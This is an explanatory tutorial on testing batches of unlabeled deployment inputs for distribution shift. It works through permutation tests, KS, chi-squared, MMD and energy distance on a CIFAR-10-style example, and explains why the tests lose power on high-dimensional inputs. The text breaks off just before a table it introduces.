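# Testing batches of deployment data for distribution shift: two-sample tests, high-dimensional inputs and dimensionality reduction

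## What a window test decides

Distribution shift, also called dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A model that sorts photographs may start to receive pictures from a new camera, pictures taken at night, or the usual pictures in different proportions. The accuracy its developers measured before release may then no longer hold. An image classifier returns an answer for any image of the right size, so it tends to fail silently, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton pointed out in *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift.

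Teams could check the model directly by comparing its answers with the right ones, called labels. But labels are often absent or arrive late, so teams commonly track the data instead, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. One way is to collect recent inputs into a batch and test whether they come from the same distribution as inputs from training time.

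### The task

P is the distribution of inputs at training time, and Q is the distribution of inputs now. Both are unknown. The team has a reference sample, which is a set of inputs known to come from P, and a window, which is a batch of recent unlabeled deployment inputs. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a stream in which the detector repeatedly receives the most recent inputs and has to determine whether Q differs from P. A procedure that decides this from two samples is called a two-sample test.

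The running example is a classifier that sorts colour photographs into 10 classes, such as cat, ship or truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The image size and classes are those of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection that Rabanser and colleagues used. The reference sample holds 1,000 images and each window holds 100.

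The developers should keep the 1,000 reference images out of training. A network is often more confident on images it was trained on, so comparing its outputs on training images with its outputs on new ones could show a difference even when the distribution of images has not changed.

### Level, power and p-value

Two samples from the same distribution will usually differ by chance, so a test has to distinguish that variation from a real change. It starts from the null hypothesis, here that P and Q are the same. It computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the samples differ, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The test's level is the highest probability of an alarm it allows when nothing has changed. Its power is the probability of an alarm when a given shift has happened.

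Counting trucks illustrates both level and power. Suppose that each class makes up 10% of the images at training time, that the classifier makes no errors, and that the team raises an alarm whenever a window of 100 images contains at least 16 trucks. If nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm is 4.0% under the binomial distribution, which is within the usual level of 0.05. (A threshold of 15 would exceed that level, at 7.3%.) If trucks now make up 20% of the images, the alarm goes off for 87% of windows. If they make up 15%, it goes off for only 43%, and if they disappear from the stream, it never goes off. Because a test's power depends on the shift, while its level does not, calling a test "powerful" means little without specifying the shift.

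The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test hold. A window with 18 trucks has a p-value of about 0.01. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the level is chosen before seeing the data, while the p-value is computed from the data. The rule is to raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below the level.

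People very often misread a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that nothing has changed. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this kind in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers. The error can be large. If 10 of 1,000 windows have really shifted, a test with a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 produces about 50 false alarms and 8 true ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is real.

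A large p-value is also weak evidence that the distribution has not shifted. When trucks make up 15% of the inputs, the rule above raises no alarm for more than half of the windows.

### The permutation test by hand

The truck rule was easy because the example assumed the exact share of trucks at training time. For most statistics, nobody knows in advance how large a value chance alone would produce. The permutation test estimates that size from the two samples.

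In a toy example, each image is reduced to its brightness on a scale from 0 to 10. The reference sample is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and the window is 9, 10.

1. Fix a statistic before looking at the data. Here it is the gap between the two means, ignoring sign. The reference mean is 5 and the window mean is 9.5, so the gap is 4.5.
2. Pool the seven values and forget which sample each came from. If nothing has changed, any two of the seven were equally likely to end up as the window. There are 21 such pairs.
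3. Compute the gap for all 21 pairs.
4. Count the pairs with a gap at least as large as the real one, including the real one, and divide by 21. The result is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if it is at or below the level.

Some of the 21 pairs:

| Pair treated as the window | Its mean | Mean of the other five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 (the real window) | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
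| 3, 5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 7, 10 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 6, 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |

No other pair reaches 4.5. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and at a level of 0.05 the test raises an alarm.

The argument requires only that the pooled values are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that under exchangeability, the p-value falls at or below any number τ with probability at most τ, whatever the statistic. In the toy case, if all 21 pairs are equally likely to be the window, the real one has the largest gap at most one time in 21. A badly chosen statistic therefore reduces power but does not produce extra false alarms.

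If the window is 8, 9 instead, both values still lie above everything in the reference sample, and the gap is 3.5. But the pair 3, 4 also gives a gap of 3.5, so the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and there is no alarm. No pair from these seven values could trigger one at 0.05. Permutation p-values move in steps, and *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that ties, or a level that falls between two steps, make the test conservative, meaning it gives fewer false alarms than its level permits. With very small samples, it may be unable to give any alarm.

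The running example has the opposite problem. There are about 10^144 ways to pick 100 images out of 1,100, so software draws a random set of shuffles instead and computes

p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the formula must add 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, because otherwise it could return a p-value of zero when nothing has changed.

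Exchangeability can fail in practice. If the 100 images in a window are consecutive frames of one video, they are nearly identical, and the test may well raise an alarm even though the mix of images over a month has not changed. Greenland and colleagues point out that, in general, a small p-value does not show which assumption was wrong.

### Which changes an unlabelled test can detect

A classifier depends on how inputs x and labels y occur together. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

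P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y).

Three standard kinds of shift each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

- Covariate shift changes the inputs, P(x), while the right label for a given input stays as it was. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
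- Label shift changes the class proportions, P(y), while each class looks the same as before.
- Concept shift changes the relation of label to input, P(y given x), while the inputs stay the same. It can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference, according to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). A shop that redefines "oversized parcel" has changed the labels without changing a single parcel.

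A test without labels compares only the input distributions, P(x) and Q(x). Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution, so the test can in principle detect it, given enough data.

A window test can usually detect label shift too, because the inputs are a mixture of the classes. In an invented example, 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%, the share who cough rises from about 10% to 14%, which a large enough window would reveal. The chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises from under 1% to 32%, so label shift can ruin a model's predictions even though the disease looks the same. The test misses label shift when one class replaces another that looks like it, because the overall mix of inputs stays the same.

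A window test on the inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, because P(x) and Q(x) are identical. The chance of an alarm equals the false-alarm rate, whatever the window size. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) therefore limit label-free detection to changes that involve the inputs.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compares the first and second halves of 20 artificial data streams. The streams come from five families, and in each the label rule changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Tests on single input columns detected nothing in four of the families. In the fifth, they detected a trace left by a quirk of the program that generates the data. Several tests on all columns jointly detected the change in all five families, but those tests used the label as an extra column, which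 isn't possible when labels are unavailable.

Real shifts are often mixtures of these kinds, and the alarm does not show which occurred. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that working out the new class proportions or correcting the model requires some assumption about how inputs and labels changed together. An alarm also does not establish that a shift is harmful, meaning that it lowers the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance.

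### A window compared with a single input

Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is the related task of deciding whether one particular input is anomalous. It is easy to confuse with window testing. Lipton and colleagues describe a case that shows the difference. A team trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of the past week's patients. Each flagged X-ray may look like the pneumonia X-rays in the training data, but the proportion of such X-rays has risen.

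At the August rate, fewer than one in ten million windows of 100 X-rays would contain five or more flagged patients. A detector that inspects one image at a time would find nothing unusual in such a window.

Testing a window for shift and testing a single input as an outlier rely on the same mathematics. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a simple outlier test is a permutation test with a window of one. Its p-value is the share of all values, including the new one, that are at least as extreme as the new one. Because the test is applied to each input separately, an ordinary X-ray gets an ordinary p-value no matter how many similar ones arrive in the same week.

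One could still score every input separately and compare the scores across a window. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by testing whether the averages of two measures of the classifier's confidence had changed. They report the AUROC, the probability that a shifted window receives a higher detection score than an unshifted one. With the network ResNet50 and windows of 1,000 images, the two confidence measures reached 88% and 90%, while a test on the full set of class probabilities reached 100%. But a test on the network's internal features reached only 83%, so a richer description of the inputs helps only if the test can use the extra information.

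Single-input detection is faster because it doesn't have to wait for a window of inputs. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial images and ran them on others. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Single-image scores separated old images from new ones only moderately, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77, but most took under a millisecond per image. The best window test detected the shift at a consistently high rate with as few as 16 images, which a drone would first have to collect. AUROC and detection rate are different measures, so these results don't directly rank the two approaches. A single-input detector is also the right tool for finding one bizarre photograph among 99 normal ones, because that photograph would barely change most window statistics.

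### From inputs to a response

Window monitoring usually starts by mapping the 3,072 input values to a lower-dimensional space, because tests on raw images lose power as the number of dimensions grows. In the running example, this reduction might keep only the 10 class probabilities that the classifier assigns to each image. A statistic then compares the reduced reference sample with the reduced window. Common choices are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which works on one dimension at a time, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works on all of them together. The monitor raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds the threshold for the chosen significance level.

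If the team chooses the reduction without using either sample, the permutation guarantee still holds, because the reduction is part of the statistic. The reduction does affect power, however. Many different images map to the same 10 probabilities, and the test will miss a shift that doesn't change the distribution of those probabilities.

The last stage is the response, in which a team might retrain the model on fresh data, or redesign it if new classes have appeared. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring in general and found that detection was largely automated, while people were still substantially involved in investigation and response. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

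## Choosing the test statistic

A permutation test keeps its level whatever the statistic, so a team can choose the statistic for the shifts it wants to detect. No statistic detects every possible shift. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) proves this with a construction. In the running example, it would mean storing 10,000 photographs drawn from the training-time distribution and from then on feeding the classifier random picks from the store, with repeats allowed. The distribution has changed, because the photographs now come from a fixed collection instead of an endless supply. But about 61% of windows of 100 picks contain no repeat, and these look exactly like fresh draws. At a level of 0.05, no test could therefore raise an alarm for more than about 42% of the windows.

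### The KS test

Suppose the reduction turns each photograph into one number, such as its brightness. For each value z, the empirical cumulative distribution F(z) is the share of a sample at or below z. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

D = largest value over z of |F_reference(z) − F_window(z)|.

In the toy example of the previous section, the reference sample was 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and the window was 9, 10. At z = 7 the reference curve is at 1 and the window curve is at 0, so D = 1. The permutation p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, because treating 3 and 4 as the window also gives a gap of 1. The difference in means gave 1/21 on the same data. The KS statistic uses only the order of the values, so it would be the same if the window were 90, 100. This makes it robust to a few corrupted values and unaffected by the choice of units, but it also discards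 how far apart the samples are.

For larger samples, a formula gives the approximate gap needed for an alarm. With n reference inputs, m window inputs and level α, it is

critical gap ≈ √(ln(2/α) / 2) × √((n + m) / (n·m)).

In the running example the first factor is 1.358 and the second is 0.105, so the gap needed is about 0.142. The formula comes from a bound: when nothing has changed, the chance that the gap exceeds M times the second factor is at most 2·exp(−2M²). Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, checked this bound by computer for unequal sample sizes up to 200 and found that it fails for only three pairs of very small samples. They conjectured that it holds for larger unequal sizes, which would include the example's 1,000 and 100.

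A gap of 0.142 means that, at some brightness, the share of images at least that dark differs by 14 percentage points between the two samples. If 5% of the incoming images have changed, the underlying cumulative distributions can differ by at most 5 points, however unusual the new images are, so a KS test on windows of 100 images will usually miss the shift.

### One test per dimension

Most reductions produce several numbers per image. The simplest extension is to run a KS test on each coordinate, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent tests at level 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level α by the number of tests, K, and raises an alarm if any p-value falls below α/K. The chance of any false alarm is then at most the sum of the individual chances, or K × α/K = α. This bound holds however the coordinates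 depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction.

Inserting α/K into the formula for the critical gap gives the following values for the running example:

| Number of KS tests | Level of each test | Gap needed in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.182 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.198 |
| 3,072 | 0.000016 | 0.254 |

The required gap grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of K, but the increase can still make the test miss a shift. Suppose 20% of the incoming photographs are darker than anything in the reference sample. If brightness is the only coordinate, the test raises an alarm for at least 92% of windows. If brightness is one of 3,072 coordinates and the others have not changed, the test misses the shift in most windows. To bring the required gap back to 0.142, the team would need windows of about 400 images.

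The correction is nearly exact for independent coordinates but too strict for strongly dependent ones, such as neighbouring pixels. If all 32 coordinates were copies of one another, the false alarm rate would be 0.0016 instead of 0.05. A team can avoid this by using the largest of the K gaps as a single statistic and shuffling whole images between the samples, which preserves the dependence between coordinates. This also takes far fewer shuffles than testing each coordinate separately. With 3,072 coordinates, separate permutation tests would each need at least 61,439 shuffles before any p-value could reach the corrected level.

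When the test statistic is the largest gap, one unsuitable coordinate can also determine the result. Pullu and colleagues tested 11 columns of a table with 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The corrected KS test raised an alarm at every position, whether or not they had injected a shift there. They traced this to columns that behave like identifiers, combined with different ways of sampling the reference and current data. A running order number, for example, would have this effect because every new value is larger than every old one.

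Separate tests also miss changes in how coordinates vary together. Suppose an image has two features, each either 0 or 1. At training time, half of the images are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). After the shift, half are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). The two distributions have no point in common, but each feature still equals 1 in half of the images. Each KS test would therefore raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed, even with a million images.

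### Counting predicted classes

If the reduction keeps only the class that the classifier predicts, the data are counts, and the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. It arranges the counts in a table with one row per sample and one column per class. The expected count in each cell, if nothing has changed, is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. The statistic is

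X² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected.

With C classes, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. For 10 classes the threshold at level 0.05 is 16.9.

Suppose the reference sample has 100 images in each predicted class, and the window has 19 trucks and 9 images in each other class. The expected number of trucks in the window is 119 × 100 / 1,100 = 10.8, and the expected number for each other class is 9.9. The window row contributes 6.9 to the statistic and the reference row 0.7. The total of 7.6 is well below the threshold, so the test raises no alarm.

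The truck rule in the previous section would have raised an alarm here. When the share of trucks doubles, the rule detects the change in 87% of windows, and the chi-squared test in only about half. But the chi-squared test can also detect an excess of cats or ships.

The approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least five per cell. With 1,000 classes and a window of 100, the average expected count in the window row is 0.1, so a permutation threshold is safer.

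### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all coordinates together by extending the comparison of averages. Two samples with different mean brightness probably come from different distributions, but distributions with equal means may still differ in spread. Comparing the average squared values as well would reveal that difference. MMD generalizes this by comparing averages of a list of features, φ(x), computed from the input x. The mean embedding of P is the average of φ(x) over P, and MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q.

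A kernel k(x, y) gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Expanding the squared distance leaves only such products, so software needs the kernel but never the features themselves:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2·E k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E denotes the average. MMD² is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q.

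The usual kernel is the Gaussian,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs and γ is the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 at distance γ and 0.02 at distance 2γ. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite list of features, and it is characteristic, which means that MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical. Other kernels lack this property. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but tails of different weight.

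The unbiased estimate from n reference inputs and m window inputs replaces each average with a sample average:

1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over ordered pairs of different inputs, and the last runs over all pairs of one reference input and one window input. Leaving out each input's similarity to itself, which is always 1, removes an upward bias. The estimate can therefore be negative, even though the quantity it estimates is a squared distance.

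For the toy brightness data with γ = 3:

1. The ten pairs within the reference sample have an average similarity of 0.641.
2. The one pair within the window, 9 and 10, has a similarity of 0.895.
3. The ten reference-window pairs have an average similarity of 0.188.
4. The estimate is 0.641 + 0.895 − 2 × 0.188 = 1.16.

There are 21 ways to choose two of the seven values as the window, and only the observed window gives a statistic as high as 1.16. The next highest is 0.77, for the pair 3, 4. The p-value is therefore 1/21, the same as with the difference in means, so the test raises an alarm.

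MMD also shows where the samples differ. The witness function, as Gretton and colleagues call it, is an image's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the window. It is positive where reference images are relatively common and negative where window images are. After an alarm, a team could sort the window's images by this function and look at those with the lowest values.

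### Setting the MMD threshold

MMD has no simple formula like the one for KS. When nothing has changed, the MMD estimate in large samples follows an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with weights that depend on the unknown distribution (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025, *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*). Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds that hold for every distribution, but these are very conservative. With 100 images in each sample and a level of 0.05, one of their thresholds for squared MMD is about 0.24, while the statistic compared with it has a mean of at most 0.02 when nothing has changed.

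Permutation gives a threshold suited to the data. The 1,100 images in the running example form 604,450 pairs, whose similarities need to be computed only once because each shuffle just regroups them into new sums. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Pullu and colleagues limited exact MMD to 3,000 rows and used a random-feature approximation for the full data.

Chatterjee and Ramdas avoid shuffling. They pair each reference input with a window input, compare each pair only with earlier pairs, and divide the sum of these comparisons by an estimate of its spread. If the distribution hasn't changed, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the threshold at level 0.05 is 1.645. They report that the test needs much less computation and loses only a little power. Because of the pairing, it would use only 100 of the 1,000 reference images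 in the running example.

### The bandwidth

A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is above zero for every shift, but whether MMD is large enough to distinguish from chance variation in a window of 100 depends on the bandwidth. In the example of two features that switch from always agreeing to always disagreeing, MMD² is (1 − exp(−1/γ²))². The table compares this value with a rough measure of chance variation for samples of 1,000 and 100.

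| Bandwidth γ | MMD² for the shift | Typical size of chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The shift is obvious at γ = 1 but indistinguishable from noise at γ = 10. A very wide kernel treats all pairs as similar, and MMD² is then close to 2/γ² times the squared distance between the means, which are the same here. With real images, a very narrow kernel treats hardly any pairs as similar, so the estimate depends on only a few pairs.

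The median rule sets γ to the median of the distances between all pairs of points in the pooled sample. In the toy data, the median of the 21 distances is 3, the value used above. The rule doesn't affect the level of a permutation test, because the pooled sample, and therefore γ, is the same in every shuffle. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) lists many papers on kernel testing that use the rule.

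The rule is popular, but Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that there was no theory of when it is a good choice. In their simulations, the rule gave the highest power for two Gaussian distributions with different means. For two Laplace distributions with different means, tested with a Laplace kernel, much larger bandwidths worked better.

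The median can also be far too large. Suppose new camera software rounds every brightness value to an even number. This moves each value by at most one level, while typical images differ by dozens. A kernel dozens of levels wide treats neighboring odd and even values as nearly identical, so MMD with the median rule would miss the change. The KS test would miss it too, because the cumulative curves barely move.

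Papers also write the kernel differently, so "the median rule" does not always mean the same test. Rabanser and colleagues write it with the squared distance divided by the median distance rather than by its square, so rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 changes the result.

Part of the weakness comes from MMD including directions in feature space that a limited sample estimates poorly. Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, split MMD² into a sum of squared differences along separate directions and keep only the leading ones, which a limited sample estimates well. In their simulations, this gave more power than standard MMD, particularly with many dimensions or samples of unequal size, and their analysis shows that the test depends less on the choice of kernel. The test would miss a shift that lies entirely in the directions it drops.

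### Energy distance

Energy distance uses distances between points directly and has no bandwidth:

energy distance = 2·E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

In the toy data, the average distance is 4.5 between the samples, 2 within the reference sample and 1 within the window, so the estimate is 2 × 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 6. No other choice of two values as the window gives an estimate this large, so the p-value is again 1/21.

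Chatterjee and Ramdas show that squared MMD with the kernel k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖) is exactly half the energy distance. The terms ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ cancel when the three averages in squared MMD are combined, leaving only the distances between points. Reddi and colleagues describe the correspondence as general, meaning informally that every suitable kernel has a matching distance that gives the same statistic, and vice versa.

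Energy distance can therefore detect changes in correlation. In the two-feature example it is 0.59, while it would be zero if nothing had changed. But large distances dominate the averages, so fine changes such as the rounding of brightness values have little effect, and there is no bandwidth to adjust to increase their effect. Energy distance also depends on the units of each coordinate. If one coordinate runs from 0 to 1,000 and the others from 0 to 1, the first determines almost the whole result. The same is true of MMD with a single bandwidth for all coordinates.

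### Combining several bandwidths

If nobody knows the scale of the next shift, a team can try several bandwidths. Reporting the smallest p-value without correction would produce too many false alarms, for the same reason as running 32 uncorrected KS tests. A Bonferroni correction would control the false alarm rate, but it would reduce power more than necessary because tests with neighbouring bandwidths tend to give similar results.

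A permutation test can account for that overlap:

1. Compute MMD² at every bandwidth for the real split and for 999 shuffles, using the same shuffles throughout.
2. At each bandwidth, rank the 1,000 splits from the largest MMD² to the smallest.
3. Give each split its best rank across the bandwidths.
4. The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, whose best rank is at least as good as the real one's.

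Suppose there are five bandwidths and 1,000 splits, including the real one, whose best rank is 10th. That bandwidth alone gives a p-value of 0.01. At each bandwidth, ten splits rank 10th or better. If they are the same ten at every bandwidth, the combined p-value is still 0.01. If they are different each time, it is 50/1,000, or 0.05, the same as with a Bonferroni correction. The test keeps its level because every shuffled split goes through the same search for its best bandwidth as the real split.

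Published tests apply the same principle in different ways. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes MMDAgg as raising an alarm if the statistic for any single kernel exceeds its cut-off. The cut-offs are strict enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below the test's level.

MMD-FUSE, which Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) introduced in *MMD-Fuse*, merges the values for all kernels into one statistic before the permutation test:

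(1/λ) · ln(average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²)).

A small λ makes this close to the average over kernels, and a large λ makes it close to the maximum. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that the plain maximum is a poor choice because it grows with every added kernel, relevant or not, and because the size of MMD² varies with the bandwidth. A permutation test using the plain maximum would still keep its level, but kernels with large, noisy values could mask a useful one.

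Ranks avoid the problem of scale. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) uses them with a different statistic. The method mixes pairs of inputs, one from each sample, in changing proportions and adds noise. If P and Q are the same, a mixture of 30% reference input and 70% window input has the same distribution as one with the proportions reversed. The statistic measures the difference between two such mirrored mixtures, and the amount of noise plays a role similar to the bandwidth. The test combines several noise levels through a soft maximum of their permutation ranks and keeps its significance level exactly at any sample size.

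In theory, searching over scales makes a test only slightly less sensitive. English and colleagues prove that when the smoothness of the difference between P and Q is unknown, the sample size n is divided by √(ln ln n) in the formula for the smallest detectable difference. For n = 1,000 the divisor is about 1.4, although such formulas leave out constant factors.

All of these methods combine kernels from a list fixed in advance or computed from the pooled sample. A team can also train a kernel to separate the reference sample from the window, but this training uses the same labels that the permutation test shuffles. To keep the test's level, the team must train on separate data or retrain the kernel for every shuffle.

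## Why high-dimensional inputs weaken the tests

Each photograph in the running example is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a team could compute MMD or energy distance directly on those lists. The permutation test keeps its level in any number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions, d, grows, however, its power falls steadily for some shifts and not at all for others, depending largely on how the input values vary together.

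### Low estimation error does not give power

Reddi and colleagues describe a common belief that kernel and distance tests work well in high dimensions. The belief is partly based on a theorem by Gretton and colleagues about estimating MMD. If kernel values lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the error of the estimate from n reference inputs and m window inputs is at most a constant times 1/√n + 1/√m. This bound does not depend on the dimension d, so for fixed n and m it is the same whether an image consists of 10 numbers or 3,072.

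The bound is correct, but it concerns the gap between the estimate and the true value, whereas a test is used to decide whether the true value is zero. If the true value shrinks as d grows, the estimate can be accurate while the test has almost no power. For a shift worked out below, the true MMD² in 3,072 dimensions is 0.00012. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 0.00012 but would never detect a shift.

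The mistaken intuition comes from a simpler problem, where estimating the mean of a normal distribution is harder than testing whether it is zero. The estimate has to be accurate in every coordinate, while the test needs only enough combined evidence that some coordinate is nonzero. Reddi and colleagues point out that for MMD, estimating it is easier than testing whether it is zero. A better estimator does not help either; in their simulations, the biased and unbiased versions of MMD had indistinguishable power.

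### What counts as the same shift

To measure the effect of dimension, an experimenter has to decide what "the same shift" means in 10 dimensions and in 3,072. Suppose P is a normal distribution with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q differs only in its mean. The experimenter could change the mean to 1 in one coordinate or in all of them. Two papers made different choices without justifying them. Gretton and colleagues changed the mean of every coordinate in one experiment, and power hardly fell as the dimension increased. In another paper, some of the same researchers changed the mean of only one coordinate, and power fell quickly.

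Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence fixed as d grows. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over inputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's density divided by Q's. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, it is

KL = ‖shift‖² / (2σ²),

where ‖shift‖ is the length of the vector between the two means. Moving one coordinate by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5 in every dimension. Moving all of them gives d/2, which is 5 in 10 dimensions and 1,536 in 3,072.

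The reason for this choice is that KL divergence limits how well any test can do. In the Gaussian case, the best possible test uses full knowledge of both distributions. It measures each input only along the direction of the shift, so its power depends on the length of the shift and not on d. If only one coordinate moves, this ideal test has the same power in every dimension, and any loss of power comes from the test under study. If every coordinate moves, the task gets easier as d grows. MMD² with the median bandwidth then stays almost constant, at 0.27 in 10 dimensions and 0.29 in 3,072, so a simulation would show no problem.

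A comparison can be fair in this sense without being realistic. For example, a new camera that brightens the whole picture shifts every pixel, so the "easy" comparison may describe it better. Fixing the KL divergence isolates the effect of dimension on a test, but it does not predict which shifts a deployed classifier will encounter.

### Squared MMD for a shifted mean

The calculation for Gaussians is short. It uses the kernel from the previous section, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), with the median rule. The squared distance between two inputs averages about 2dσ², so the median distance γ is about σ√(2d). (The MMD² formula that Reddi and colleagues derive corresponds to a kernel with 2γ² in place of γ², and they take the median as σ√d. Together these give the same function.)

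1. With this bandwidth the kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2dσ²)). The exponent is a sum over coordinates, so the kernel is a product of one factor per coordinate.
2. In a coordinate that has not moved, the difference between two inputs is normal with variance 2σ². The average of its factor is (1 + 2/d)^(−1/2).
3. The average similarity within P is the product of d such factors, A = (1 + 2/d)^(−d/2). The average within Q is the same. For large d, A is close to 1/e, or 0.37.
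4. Between P and Q, the shift multiplies the average by exp(−‖shift‖²/(2σ²(d + 2))).
5. MMD² is the two averages within the distributions minus twice the average between them, or 2A · (1 − exp(−‖shift‖²/(2σ²(d + 2)))).
6. For small t, 1 − exp(−t) is about t. Therefore

MMD² ≈ ‖shift‖² / ((d + 2) · e · σ²).

For a shift of one standard deviation, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.031 in 10 dimensions and 0.00012 in 3,072, although the KL divergence is 0.5 in both cases. The MMD shrinks because the kernel bandwidth has to grow with √d for any two images to count as similar, so a shift of fixed length becomes smaller relative to the bandwidth.

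Reddi and colleagues simulated this shift with bandwidths ranging from a constant to a multiple of d, and power fell with dimension for all of them. With a constant bandwidth, MMD² shrinks exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/d.

It also shrinks exponentially in their example of Laplace distributions with a median bandwidth, partly because the kernel uses the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, which grows with d, while the bandwidth comes from the straight-line distance, which grows with √d. A bandwidth proportional to d restores the slower 1/d decline.

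A change in spread is even harder to detect. In another of their examples, one coordinate's variance is 4 instead of 1 and the rest stay the same. The KL divergence is 0.81, more than for the shifted mean, but MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/d². In 3,072 dimensions, MMD² is about 0.0000003.

### Chance variation shrinks more slowly

A small MMD² does not by itself imply low power, because the chance variation of the estimate may shrink too. A formula in Gao and Shao (2021), *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, settles the matter for this example. When nothing has changed, the variance of the unbiased estimate is

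[2/(n(n−1)) + 4/(nm) + 2/(m(m−1))] · V²,

where V² = E k(x₁, x₂)² − 2·E k(x₁, x₂)k(x₁, x₃) + (E k(x₁, x₂))² for three independent inputs. V² measures how much the similarity of a pair varies beyond what each input's own average similarity explains. For the Gaussian example, V is about 1/(e√d). The chance variation therefore falls with √d, while MMD² falls with d.

The table applies this to a reference sample of 1,000, a window of 100 and a shift of one standard deviation. The last column gives the approximate power at level 0.05.

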